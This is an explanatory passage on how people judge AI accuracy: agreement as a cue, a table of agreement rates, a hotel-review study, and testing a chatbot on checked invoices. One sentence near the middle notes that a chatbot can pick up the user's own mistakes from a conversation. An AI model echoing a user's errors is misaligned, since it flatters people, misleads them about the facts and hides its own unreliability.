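In the token experiment, frequent users of AI projected their own choices onto it about as much as other people did. One likely reason is that in everyday life nobody tells them whether a chatbot's answers are right, so they need some other sign, and an obvious one is whether it agrees with them. Research by Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin from 2021, cited by He and colleagues, found that without feedback, people relied on an AI more if it agreed with them on answers they felt sure of.

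Agreement with an AI is better evidence of its accuracy for skilled people than for unskilled ones. The next table shows how often a user and an AI would agree on questions with two possible answers, if their mistakes were unrelated. If the user is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

| How often the user is right | Agreement with an AI that is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time |
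|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A user who is right 90% of the time can see that the two systems differ, although she will underrate both. A user who is only guessing will find them equally bad, however long he uses them. This would make people who are bad at a task think less of an AI that is good at it, even if they didn't project their own weaknesses onto it.

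The hotel review experiment fits this idea. The AI got eight out of ten right, but the least accurate quarter of participants thought it got 4.7 right, and the most accurate quarter thought 6.9. This pattern could also arise if people who already thought well of the AI scored higher by taking more of its advice. Agreement with a chatbot is even weaker evidence that it is right when it has picked up the user's own mistakes from the conversation.

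What users learn about where a system fails may go out of date. At least four of GPT-3.5 Turbo's five failure patterns in school maths no longer met the researchers' threshold in GPT-4o. Someone who had learned to avoid those problems would have kept doing them by hand unnecessarily, and might not have expected the new model's mistakes.

Experience with AI on one task is also a poor guide to how well it will do another, because its abilities are so uneven. In everyday use, people have little reason to look for its weak spots, and few ask a chatbot to do sums they have already done.

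The translator could learn more by giving the chatbot 50 of last year's invoices that the accountant has already checked, including some in foreign currencies, and counting its mistakes. If it got 40 right, its true accuracy on invoices like these would probably be between about 67% and 89%. This estimate isn't very precise, but it doesn't depend on how good she is at bookkeeping, and she can repeat the test whenever the model changes.
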